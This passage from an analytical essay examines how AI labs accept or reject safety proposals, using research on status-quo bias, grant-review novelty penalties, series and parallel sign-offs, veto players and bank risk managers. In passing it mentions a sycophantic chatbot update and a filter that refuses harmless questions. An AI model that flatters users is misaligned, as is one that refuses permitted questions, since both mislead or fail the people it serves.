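Even a researcher with every file would have trouble calculating a single refusal rate, because so few of these refusals were complete. Microsoft says it changed Image Creator, Google added disclaimers to Bard, Meta stopped recommending the filters, and OpenAI shelved adult mode two months after disregarding its advisers. Counting refusals on the day of the meeting will give a far higher rate than counting them a year later. For a better measure, a lab would have to log each proposal with the evidence offered, the decision, the reason, and the state of the product twelve months later. OpenAI's framework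 promises a record of the advice and decisions handled by its Safety Advisory Group, but a warning about how HH spoke to users would never have gone to that group.

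## Do organisations reject disruptive ideas more often than they should?

Leaks and court records show that companies have rejected safety proposals, but not whether the same proposals would have done better if presented differently. Researchers can test this in experiments by giving two groups the same choice and changing one detail.

People who cite this research often treat two claims as one. The first is that individuals tend to have a status-quo bias, preferring whatever is already in place more than its merits justify. The second is that an organisation's reviewers and budget panels may screen out ideas that would disturb the way it works. If the second claim is true, a lab would tend to refuse both the analyst's break reminder and a delay to a launch. Status-quo bias would also count against the reminder, but it could protect a safeguard that the lab already has.

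### When a refusal is a mistake

Companies are right to refuse most ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate by Stevens and Burley that executives handle an average of more than 3,000 ideas for every commercial success. A company that refused everything would be right nearly every time, so a high share of correct refusals is poor evidence of good judgement.

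Whether a lab rejects proposals too often depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a proposal has probability p of being needed. If the lab approves it, the lab gains B if it was needed and loses C if it wasn't. Approval is worthwhile on average when p is greater than C/(B + C).

Suppose a one-month delay costs $40 million, and releasing a model with a hidden fault that the delay would have caught does $400 million of harm. The lab should then delay whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. Suppose also that the head of product receives 20 proposals for such delays, each with a 15% chance of catching a fault. Approving them all costs $800 million, and about 17 of the delays are unnecessary. Refusing them all lets through about three faults, which do $1.2 billion of harm. A manager who refused all 20 would be right about 17 times but would have chosen the more expensive policy.

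The calculation also depends on whose losses the lab counts. If only $100 million of that harm would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers, a lab that counted only its own losses would need a 40% chance of a fault to justify a delay. It would reject all 20 proposals even if it had no psychological bias.

Researchers can rarely tell whether an organisation was right to reject an idea, because nobody finds out what the idea would have achieved. Instead, they look for decisions that change because of something that shouldn't matter, such as which option is labelled "current".

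### Keeping what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Some students saw a plain list of options, while others saw the same list with one option described as the current arrangement. Most were first-year business students, and none were paid for their answers.

In one question, students had to divide a highway safety commission's budget between research on safer cars and research on safer roads. When they chose from four splits and weren't told the current one, 5 of 28 students (18%) gave 70% to cars. When they were told that the commission already split its money that way, 25 of 48 (52%) did so. When they were told that the current split was a different one, 16% gave 70% to cars.

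Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the results of six such questions and fitted a simple rule to them. If N is the share of people who choose an option from a plain list, then:

- the share who choose it when it is the status quo is 0.17 + 0.83N
- the share who choose it when something else is the status quo is 0.83N.

Suppose that 45% of a group of managers would choose to hold a model back for a month rather than launch it if the options were presented neutrally. By this rule, 54% would choose to hold it back if waiting were the status quo, and only 37% if launching were. An option needs about 40% support under neutral wording to win a majority as the status quo, but about 60% to win one as the alternative. The status quo label helps unpopular options most. An option that 10% of people would choose under neutral wording gains about 15 percentage points, while one that 90% would choose gains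 less than 2.

These figures come from students who each answered alone about invented situations, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a meeting. In the versions with a status quo, that option was also always listed first, so some students may have just ticked the first box.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, removed that flaw by shuffling the options. They repeated four of the questions with two groups of a little over 300 Americans recruited online, and published their plans before collecting data. They judged the original groups too small, with an average 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those reported.

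The bias held up in three of the four questions, which were about research budgets, investments and job offers. It mostly disappeared in the fourth, where people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest that switching colours costs nothing and has a certain result, whereas people may imagine hidden costs in changing jobs even when the question mentions none. If so, managers are likely to prefer the present arrangement most strongly when the effects of a change are hard to predict, as they are for most changes to a chatbot's behaviour.

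The safety budget produced the strongest effect of the four. The odds that people chose a given split were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current split as when a different split was current. This experiment comes closest to a safety decision, but the participants were dividing money already meant for safety and didn't have to give up any sales to spend it.

Real decisions show a similar pattern. Xiao and colleagues describe a comparison by Johnson and colleagues (1993) of car insurance in two US states with different defaults. In Pennsylvania, drivers had the full right to sue and could give up part of it for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey, drivers could get the full right by paying more, and 20% did. Differences between the states may explain some of the gap, but it seems too wide for them to explain all of it.

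### Good reasons to leave things alone

Keeping the present arrangement is often sensible, because changing takes money or effort, the result is uncertain, and an option that somebody once chose was at least acceptable to that person. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude such reasons by telling participants, in several questions, that switching was free, and they still found a bias toward the status quo. Managers at a lab are rarely assured that switching is free.

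The argument that a product's current design has already been inspected holds only if someone did inspect it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that had to move because of a mine. Planners offered the townspeople scores of new layouts, and they picked one very like the old town, whose streets had grown up over centuries without a plan. The same doubt applies to the analyst's chatbot, which has no break reminder. That absence is some evidence against adding one if the lab once considered reminders and found that they upset people in distress. If nobody ever raised the idea, the head of product has no earlier judgement to defer to.

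Samuelson and Zeckhauser also expected status quo bias to be stronger at work than in their questionnaire, because every question told students that they had a decision to make. At work, somebody first has to notice that there is one. A scheduled launch is on the calendar but a missing feature isn't, so the analyst has to get her colleagues to consider adding the feature before she can persuade them to do it.

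### Uncertainty and creative ideas

People who are attached to the present don't necessarily dislike new ideas. *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010) tested for a dislike of new ideas and found it only under certain conditions.

In their first experiment, 73 people took a test that measures how quickly they pair words such as "novel" and "practical" with pleasant or unpleasant words. To make some of them feel uncertain, the researchers told them they might win extra money in a random lottery. On a scale where zero means no preference, those people leaned slightly towards practicality (0.15), while the others leaned towards creativity (0.23 in the other direction). When the researchers asked them directly, both groups rated creativity favourably and about equally.

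The second experiment used 140 undergraduates. Half wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and half argued that problems have several. All then rated the creativity of a running shoe that adjusted its fabric to cool the foot. The students who had argued for a single solution rated it 5.06 out of 7, and the others 5.76.

The shoe result is limited evidence about rejection, because the students rated how creative the shoe was and nobody asked them whether to make it. Both groups scored it well above the middle of the scale. The bias measured by the word test accounted for only about an eighth of the gap between the groups, so most of the essay's effect came about in some other way. The study still has some bearing on launch meetings, which push people towards a single answer under uncertainty, roughly as the essay was meant to do.

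It is less clear which idea would be at a disadvantage in that meeting. A break reminder is an uncreative proposal, while the new model is novel and unpredictable. If uncertainty makes people wary of novelty, it could make them wary of the launch.

### How expert reviewers treat novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues worked with a US medical school that was about to hold a grant competition for research on a hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers from the school as reviewers and randomly gave each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to score out of 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities, and reviewers did not know who else was reviewing.

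To measure novelty, the team had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. They analysed the 689 scores for which they had full information on the applicants. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones that were otherwise alike. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

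The strength of this finding depends on how Boudreau and colleagues made the proposals "otherwise alike". They adjusted for the applicant's record, the topic, the length of the proposal and several other features. Without any adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points with a margin of error that easily includes zero, so the reviewers' actual scores hardly distinguished novel proposals from ordinary ones. The researchers argue that a missing feature is an unlikely explanation for the penalty, because adding more adjustments generally made it larger. They also concede that they can't rule out that highly novel research does turn out worse on average.

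In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) estimated that a typical increase in novelty (one standard deviation) lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places in a field of 150. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the drop.

The experiment's firmest result is that closeness to a subject caused reviewers to give lower scores, which the researchers could establish because chance decided who read what. Reviewers whose own work was nearest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those furthest away, probably because experts see more of what could go wrong. If only the closest experts had done the scoring, proposals would have moved by more than 30 places on average, so the choice of reviewers probably mattered more to most applicants than how novel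 their idea was.

If the same holds inside a lab, the engineers who know the chatbot best will find the most faults in the break reminder, such as a timer that resets when a user changes device, or a pop-up like the last one, which broke the screen reader. Safety specialists will be equally good at finding faults in a launch. Each group would be hardest on the proposals closest to its own work, even if its members weren't protecting their own interests. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were marking down rivals and found none.

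Rejection can also discourage later work. Boudreau and colleagues cite research in which applicants abandoned between a third and a half of rejected projects, along with the related lines of work. The same may happen at an AI lab, where wrongly rejecting one proposal could lead the analyst not to write several others.

### Panels that spend a company's own money

Grant reviewers have no stake in the medical school's profits, so a study of a company offers evidence closer to an AI lab. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) studied an engineering consultancy with several thousand engineers in more than 40 countries. Any employee could apply for research money, and eight panels of senior managers and leading engineers decided how much to give. The researchers analysed the company's records of applications, including refused ones, interviewed 29 applicants and panel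 members, and observed a meeting that dealt with 22 applications.

Projects of middling novelty received the largest share of the money they requested, and very novel ones received less. Projects with no novelty did worse than those with some, and the company had set the money aside for new work, so the pattern is not a simple dislike of new ideas.

The researchers open with a scene assembled from records, interviews and observation. A panel that is running late considers a project on designing intensive-care rooms that let patients sleep. One member calls it "just too out there". Another says that clients should pay for it. A third points out that the company's strategy mentions hospitals. The budget is nearly gone, and the chair suggests funding 30% of the project so the panel can move on.

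Anyone who has proposed a safety change will probably recognise that compromise. Approving part of a proposal can be a fair way to test it, but the approved version may be too limited to work, and its failure then counts against the whole idea. If the analyst's lab agreed to show the reminder after ten hours instead of three, almost no users would see it, and the lab would report that it made no difference.

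Criscuolo and colleagues argue that a busy panel is less receptive to unfamiliar ideas because they take more effort to judge. ESMT Berlin, the business school where one of them works, reports that the panel's workload and composition affected what it funded. In *The biases that keep good R&D projects from getting funded*, the school suggests limiting the number of projects a panel handles. It also mentions companies that made the opposite mistake and put too much money into ideas they had not evaluated properly. That is the more worrying of the two mistakes when the new idea is a product that could hurt people.

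The study measured money awarded, so it can't establish whether the very novel projects deserved more. It also covered only one company's small grants, which averaged under $25,000 in 2008. A panel might think much harder about delaying a model worth billions than about awarding a grant of that size.

### Whose idea it is

An idea's chances of being accepted can depend on where it comes from as well as what it proposes. Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), in *Biases in the selection stage of bottom‐up strategy formulation*, analysed innovation proposals inside a large multinational consumer goods firm. They found that evaluators favoured people from their own part of the organisation and undervalued ideas from elsewhere.

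To a product manager, a safety team that reports to a head of safety is another part of the organisation. On this evidence, its proposals might do better if its members sat with the product team. Microsoft gave a similar reason for closing its ethics and society team, saying the work was moving into the product groups. But the same favouritism would make the relocated safety staff too generous when judging their new colleagues' launches. Criscuolo and colleagues expected something similar in the consultancy, arguing that panel members who share a location with an applicant overestimate the applicant's merits and overlook problems.

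Safety proposals face a further difficulty that an idea for a new shampoo doesn't, because many of them imply that a colleague got something wrong. If the analyst suggests extending a distress-detection project that the head of product started, she is supporting his work. But if she uses the same figures to argue that his target for returning users is hurting people, he may judge her loyalty along with her evidence. The experiments above didn't test for this, because the grant applicants were anonymous and the running shoe had no bearing on anyone's career.

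The people judging a proposal also take a risk. Criscuolo and colleagues point out that academic reviewers usually work in confidence, whereas members of a company panel have to state their views in front of colleagues and may face criticism for them afterwards. At the consultancy, anyone on the company's intranet could see the panels' decisions. In a lab, a manager who supports a delay does so in front of people who have worked late for weeks to meet the date. Some who privately agree with the safety team may therefore stay quiet, and better evidence wouldn't change that, because the cause is neither status-quo bias nor a dislike of novelty.

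### Which option is the status quo?

None of these studies tested safety proposals or took place in an AI lab. To apply them, one has to decide what counts as the status quo, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser define as doing nothing or keeping to a current or previous decision. Under either part of this definition, the status quo for the break reminder is to leave it out, since the chatbot has no reminder and nobody has decided to add one.

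Before a launch, the status quo is different for users and for the lab. Users don't have the new model yet, so for them the cautious option of not releasing it keeps things as they are. But the lab has usually decided to launch months earlier, fixed a date, briefed its sales staff and perhaps told the press. Calling the launch off means reversing all of that.

In an experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, students played airline managers who had to lease aircraft for two consecutive years, one with a good economic forecast and one with a bad forecast. They could change the lease between years at no cost. When the bad forecast came first, 43% of students leased the large fleet for that year. When it came second, after they had planned for a good year, 57% did. Some students seem to have kept their earlier plan even though the reason for it had gone.

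With 28 students in one group and 23 in the other, that difference could easily be chance, so the airline result is only suggestive. A stronger reason to treat the planned launch as the status quo is that it will happen unless someone acts to stop it. Xiao and colleagues note that people often regret a bad result more when it follows from something they did than from something they let happen. This tendency, called omission bias, is distinct from status-quo bias, and some evidence suggests that the two work independently, but both favour going ahead with the launch.

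Organisations don't necessarily reject disruptive ideas too often when those ideas come early. Three months before a launch, when no date has been set, the status quo is an unreleased model, and somebody has to argue for releasing it. A safety team that asks for an extra month of testing at that stage is helping to write the plan, whereas two days before the launch it would be asking people to abandon the plan, even if the request and evidence are the same.

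Past decisions can also anchor how much people will accept. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students divided water between a town and its farmers during a drought. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet of water, they gave it 153,000 on average. When the previous figure was 300,000, they gave it 200,000, so the average rose by about a quarter of the increase in the starting point. If a lab tested its last model for safety for two weeks, a request for six weeks may get only three, regardless of how much testing the new model needs.

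### When the bias protects a safeguard

Once a product is out, the existing version has the advantage. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine running a firm that could move between an old office and a newer, better-placed one, with the new landlord covering the cost of the move. Those in the newer office wanted an average rent cut of 22.4% to go back to the old one. Those in the old office would pay extra to move to the newer one, but only the equivalent of 10.1% on the same basis, less than half as much.

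By the same reasoning, a lab will find it harder to remove a risky feature than to leave it out in the first place. This is a weakness in iterative deployment, because by the time a problem appears, the feature is part of its users' status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's example is Coca-Cola, which replaced its drink with a sweeter recipe that people had preferred in blind tastings. Drinkers who knew what they were losing wanted the old recipe back, and it went on to outsell the new one by three to one. OpenAI met a similar reaction when it tried to retire GPT-4o.

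Users in an A/B test don't know what the company has changed, so the test can miss the anger that follows when people learn that a feature has gone. A manager who refuses to remove a feature because he expects that anger isn't necessarily biased, since his customers' attachment to the feature means that removing it would hurt the company.

The bias helps safety staff when a safeguard is already in place. Under OpenAI's rule on safety cases for research jobs, for example, the default is not to run the job. The table sorts some decisions by what users have now and what the lab has already decided.

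| Decision | What users have now | What the lab has already decided | Option the bias probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a break reminder to a live chatbot | No reminder | Nothing | Refusing the reminder |
| Delay a launch two days before the date | The older model | To launch | Launching |
| Set a testing period before any date exists | The older model | Nothing | Waiting |
| Allow erotica in ChatGPT, early 2026 | A ban | To lift the ban | Unclear, though the ban remained |
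| Retire a model that some users love | The model | Varies | Keeping the model, even if it is less safe |
| Remove a filter that refuses harmless questions | The filter | To have the filter | Keeping the filter |

The last row shows that keeping a safeguard doesn't always improve safety. A filter that made sense for a weaker model may now mostly annoy people, and the computing it uses could be put to better use. A proposal to remove it would face the same inertia as the break reminder, along with the fear of being the person who removed a safeguard. Some labs may therefore reject too many new safeguards and keep too many old ones.

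### A test that a lab could run

A lab could measure status quo bias in its own managers with an experiment like Samuelson and Zeckhauser's. Every manager would read a realistic memo about a model with a possible fault, with the same evidence and costs. Half the managers, chosen at random, would read that the launch is set for the 12th and the safety team proposes to hold the model for a month. The other half would read that the model is due to stay in testing for another month and the product team proposes to release it on the 12th.

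Both groups would choose between the same two dates. If the managers behaved like the students, the share who preferred to wait would be 17 percentage points higher in the second group. The lab would need about 270 managers to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Most labs couldn't spare that many for one memo, but several labs could pool their results.

A gap would show that the wording was affecting decisions, but not which group had decided well. To judge that, the lab would need cases in which it later learned whether the fault was real. It could take old cases, remove the details that identify them, and ask managers who had not been involved to make the decisions again. The memos would have to cover both launches that went smoothly and launches that ended in a rollback, or the managers would soon learn that the right answer was always to wait.

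## How does adding a sign-off or a veto change what gets through?

In that experiment, each manager would decide alone. At a lab, a launch or a safety proposal usually has to get past several people, so the result depends on how many of them must agree as well as on how well each one judges. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz showed that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers changes how often it makes each of these errors.

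### Approval in series and in parallel

In one of their arrangements, a project moves up to the next level only if the level below approves it, so everybody has to say yes. This is approval in series. In the other, one person's approval is enough, which is approval in parallel. If each of n reviewers approves a certain kind of project with probability p, and they judge independently, the project gets through with probability:

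- pⁿ in series
- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in parallel.

Requiring another team's sign-off adds a reviewer in series, so a proposal needs every reviewer's approval. If a team that one executive has turned down can ask another, the lab has approval in parallel, and one yes is enough.

Suppose a lab plans 100 launches, 10 of them unsafe, and a reviewer passes 90% of the safe ones and 40% of the unsafe ones. On average, one reviewer lets through 4 unsafe launches and blocks 9 safe ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 16% of the unsafe launches pass (0.4 × 0.4), along with 81% of the safe ones. If approval from either reviewer is enough, 64% of the unsafe launches pass, along with 99% of the safe ones.

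Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the calculation to a committee in which at least k of n members must approve. The chance that exactly j members approve is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where p is each member's chance of approving and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from n. Adding this up for every j from k to n gives the chance of approval. If at least two of three members must approve, that chance is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 97% for a safe launch and 35% for an unsafe one.

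| Rule, per 100 launches | Unsafe launches released | Safe launches held | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| Two in series | 1.6 | 17.1 | 185 |
| Two in parallel | 6.4 | 0.9 | 115 |
| Any two of three | 3.5 | 2.5 | 300 |

Series review takes less work than a committee of three because the second reviewer reads only the 85 launches that the first one passed. The committee makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, since one person's occasional mistake no longer decides the outcome, but it takes three times the work.

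Adding a second sign-off prevents 2.4 unsafe releases and holds up 8.1 more safe launches, so it is worth adding if an unsafe release does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless hold, before counting the reviewer's time. A third sign-off would prevent only about one more unsafe release and hold up another 7.3 safe launches, so an unsafe release would have to do about 7.6 times as much harm. A model that might help someone build a bioweapon easily justifies a third sign-off, while a new colour for the send button doesn't justify a second.

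These calculations treat a hold as permanent. In practice, a lab usually fixes the fault or satisfies the reviewer and launches a few weeks later, so a needless hold does less harm.

### Five teams and one pop-up

Suppose the analyst's break reminder also needs approval from five teams (product, engineering, design, legal and policy), and each team independently approves 80% of good proposals. The reminder then has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being approved by all five, even though none of them is hostile to safety. For an 80% chance overall, each team would have to approve about 96% of good proposals.

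So the rule that keeps a dangerous launch away from users can also keep a good safeguard away from them. Whether unanimity is a sensible rule depends on what a wrong approval costs. Sah and Stiglitz compare the total loss from approving every bad project with the total gain from approving every good one, and call the ratio β. When β is 1, approving everything would break even. If a reviewer approves good projects with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, requiring all n to agree beats any lower threshold when

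β ≥ [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)] × (p₁/p₂)ⁿ⁻¹

If each of the five teams would approve 40% of useless proposals, the right-hand side is (0.2/0.6) × 2⁴, or about 5.3. Requiring unanimity would then make sense only if approving every safety proposal would do more than five times as much harm as good, which is hard to believe of pop-ups that users can dismiss. If half the proposals work, and the gain from a good one is five times the loss from a useless one, β is 0.2 and the best rule is approval by three of the five teams. That rule would let through 94% of good proposals and 32% of useless ones, and the lab could drop the useless ones after a trial.

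Each team that a company adds to its list of required signatures adds one required approval. Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but fewer than one for each added member. When reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, two new members justify about one more required approval.

The 33% depends on the five teams judging independently. If they all rely on the same A/B test, they will mostly approve or refuse together, and the chance of approval moves towards 80%. That makes the reminder more likely to be approved, but the same overlap makes launch reviews less useful.

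### Second checks that check less

Suppose three of the ten unsafe launches have a fault that none of the lab's tests can detect, and each reviewer misses one in seven of the others. One reviewer still releases 4 unsafe launches on average. Two in series release 3.1, compared with 1.6 if all their misses were independent. If their false alarms are still independent, they also hold up 17 safe launches, so the second sign-off delays as many safe launches as before for about a third of the benefit. A second committee reading the same test results would probably have passed OpenAI's sycophantic update too.

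People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search noisy, mammogram-like images for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second person could not see what the first had found, neither became less careful, and pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone.

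In another experiment, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for three-quarters of the session and then removed them, as though the partner had become tired. In that last stretch, second inspectors found 3.1 of the 9 targets, about as many as people working alone. The pairs found 6.1, so a second inspection still helped. The experiment used small groups in a university laboratory, without the pressure of a launch date.

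Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review that draws on the study, reports that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

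*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each drug. The researchers judged the process "performative at best". A nurse told them that no law required two signatures for oral medicines, but that the children's service had refused outright to drop the rule.

A head of safety at a lab who receives a summary with "approved by engineering, legal and policy" at the top is in the same position as the second nurse. She would do better to read the test results before she sees the other signatures.

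Extra protection may also change what people submit for review. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan asked whether more guards at nuclear plants might produce less security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's reasons as common-mode error (one failure that defeats every guard at once), shirking, and overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. Its simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three. If a product team relied on the safety team to catch its mistakes and submitted 20 unsafe launches instead of 10, two independent reviewers in series would release 3.2 of them. That is fewer than the 4 that one reviewer released before, but the second sign-off would have lost most of its value.

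### When the reviewers want different things

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation has the same goals but sometimes makes mistakes. Safety and product teams often disagree about the goal too. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), a political science paper, covers that case. It defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their aims, the harder the status quo is to change.

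Suppose a lab tests each model for four weeks, and every team must agree to any change. Each team accepts a new period if it is closer to what the team wants than four weeks is. The product team wants five weeks, so it accepts anything between four and six. The safety team wants ten, so it accepts anything between four and sixteen, and the two teams can agree on up to six weeks. If legal, which wants seven, also gets a veto, the same periods can still pass, because legal accepts everything that the other two do. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". But if the product team wanted three weeks, the period could not change, because product would refuse every increase and safety would refuse every decrease.

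Counting signatures can therefore mislead, because a lab could require eight teams to approve each launch even though only two of them affect the result. By this reasoning, a safety team that always accepts what the product team accepts adds nothing, although it might still catch a mistake.

Tsebelis warns against treating stability as good or bad in itself, because its value depends on whether you like the status quo. A lab that gives every team a veto over everything protects whatever already exists, including dangerous features.

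Removing vetoes can speed up decisions a great deal. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Union, where for years each government could in practice block legislation. After the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, the EU passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed its single market within five years.

People also look for ways around a veto. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the French government's ordinances, the governing majority put the same measures to parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not block. A product team could similarly avoid some sign-offs by calling a new model an update, if updates need fewer of them.

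### Having the right to decide, and actually deciding

A person can hold a veto and still have little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows little about a subject will usually approve what her subordinate suggests if their aims aren't too far apart, because she might choose something worse herself. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

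In their model, the superior learns what she needs to know with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. The superior decides whenever she is informed. The subordinate gets his way when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a head of safety can veto any launch but only has time to study one in four, while the product team understands its own AI model nine times out of ten. The product team then effectively decides 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68%, of launches, even though she could veto any of them.

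When decision-makers are overloaded or rushed, real authority shifts to their subordinates. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished, and by then usually have to accept it. A safety team that first sees a model two days before launch is in much the same position. An advisory team that has worked on the model for months may have more influence than that safety team, if the chief executive trusts its judgement and has no time to repeat its tests.

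Still, formal power affects how hard people work, because staff who expect to be overruled have less reason to run an extra test. Suppose a chief executive forms her own view half the time, and the safety team values her choice 40% as much as its own. If she can always overrule the team, its investigation matters only in the other half of cases, so its reward for investigating is 50% of what it would be without her. If the team's decision is final, the reward is 80% (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), because a team that did no work would still get her choice half the time. This is probably the best argument for a veto apart from the arithmetic, and it holds even if the team never uses the veto.

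The drawback is that the chief executive loses control, even when the safety team is wrong. The safety team may also hear less from the product team. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's will tell her less if she can use what she learns to overrule him. A veto for the safety team puts the product team in the subordinate's position, so an engineer who would have mentioned an odd result over lunch may hesitate to do so.

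### What a veto can cost

Needless holds are the most visible drawback. In the invented case, two sign-offs in series hold 17 of the 90 safe launches. Some of those launches might improve safety, for example by introducing a model that is better at recognising a user in crisis.

A veto holder who worries about blame may hold launches that the company would want to release. If she thinks passing an unsafe launch would be 100 times worse for her career than holding a safe one, she will refuse any launch with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe (1 in 101). If an unsafe release is only 10 times as bad for the company as a needless hold, the company would want her to refuse only above about 9% (1 in 11). She would therefore hold a launch with a 5% risk that the company would want released, and everyone would think her prudent. If the head of product's bonus depends on the launch date,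 he has the opposite bias, so giving him the decision instead would replace one distorted judgement with another.

A veto can also make other people less careful. An engineer who notices a fault may assume that the safety team has already seen it, whereas without a veto he would know that it might reach users unless he spoke up. If the product team stopped checking and left everything to the safety team, the lab would be back to one reviewer, with 4 unsafe releases instead of 1.6. Cymek's results suggest that people don't usually reduce their checking that much, though her subjects' careers didn't depend on the answer. Research on what happens when risk officers at banks gain power is a better guide to the size of these effects than the invented numbers above.

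### Writing the rule

Whether a veto is useful or harmful depends largely on details that companies can settle in advance, such as who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the tests are inconclusive for 20 of the 100 launches, and 4 of those 20 are unsafe. If the product team has to show that a launch is safe, the lab holds all 20, including 16 safe ones. If the safety team has to show that a launch is dangerous, the 4 unsafe ones go out. Holding all 20 is better if an unsafe release does more than four times as much harm as a needless hold, so the burden should fall on the product team when the possible harm is severe or hard to undo.

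For the break reminder, the same reasoning supports the opposite rule. A useless pop-up does little harm and the lab can remove it in a day, so the reminder could run for three months unless the product team shows that it is harmful. The analyst would no longer have to prove a benefit that her lab's tests are too small to detect.

The default outcome matters most when reviewers are short of time. Suppose the safety team can review only 50 of the 100 launches, chosen at random. If every launch needs its sign-off, the other 50 wait, so the lab allows 2 unsafe launches and holds up 49.5 safe ones. If the team does the same reviews but has only a veto, the other 50 go ahead, so the lab allows 7 unsafe launches and holds up 4.5 safe ones.

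In addition to a rule against "filibuster" like OpenAI's, a lab could set a deadline after which an undecided case goes to the chief executive with a list of the unfinished tests. The lab could then launch without those tests only if someone decided to.

A veto also needs a rule on overrides. If nobody can override it, one anxious or mistaken person can stop the company indefinitely, and if the head of product can override it freely, it has little effect. Aghion and Tirole describe a middle arrangement in which a superior can reverse a subordinate's decision only with great difficulty, as when a legislature removes a president by impeachment. The superior then steps in only when a lot is at stake. A lab could get a similar effect by requiring the chief executive to explain each override to the board in writing before the launch. The requirement has to be demanding enough to discourage casual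 overrides, but not so demanding that a chief executive leaves a plainly mistaken refusal in place.

A written record of overrides also shows the lab what happens when a launch that the safety team refused goes ahead, which is hard to learn any other way. If the chief executive overrides 20 refusals in five years and 15 of those launches cause no trouble, the team is probably refusing too many. The share of needless refusals overall is presumably below 15 in 20, though, because she would tend to override the weakest ones. The lab should also record launches that the team approved but that later had to be withdrawn. Otherwise it will count only the team's needless refusals, and reviewers will learn to approve too much.

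## What happened when other industries gave risk staff a say?

The best measurements of how a second approval affects decisions come from banks. A bank makes thousands of loans a year and learns within a year or two which borrowers have stopped paying, so researchers can count its mistakes.

### A bank that sent its riskier loans to a second reader

In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied about 76,000 mortgage applications that a large European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer collected each applicant's details and entered them into the bank's system, which rated the applicant from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The loan officer could approve most applications alone, but a risk manager also had to approve those with a poor rating or a loan that was large relative to the home's value.

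The bank paid loan officers by the volume they lent, while risk managers drew a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. Risk managers never spoke to applicants. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by phone or email, and usually decided within a day or two. The bank also expected them to accept a certain share of the applications they reviewed, which kept them from refusing everything, and they accepted about 80%.

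Loans that risk managers had approved defaulted slightly more often than the others (3.18% against 2.81%), because the bank sent them only the riskier ones. Berg therefore compared applications on either side of the cut-off. From May 2009, for loans of between 90% and 100% of the home's value, a loan officer could approve an applicant rated 5 without a risk manager, but not one rated 6. The applicants rated 6 should have defaulted a little more often, but 2.54% of them defaulted within two years, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5. Berg estimated that involving a risk manager cut the odds of default by about two-thirds. He found no such drop before May 2009, when the bank had no cut-off at that point.

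Berg also tested the effect of a May 2009 rule change that required a risk manager for more kinds of loan. The odds of default on those kinds of loan fell by almost 60% relative to loans that the change did not affect. Berg (2015), the published version of the study, reports an overall reduction in default rates of more than 50%.

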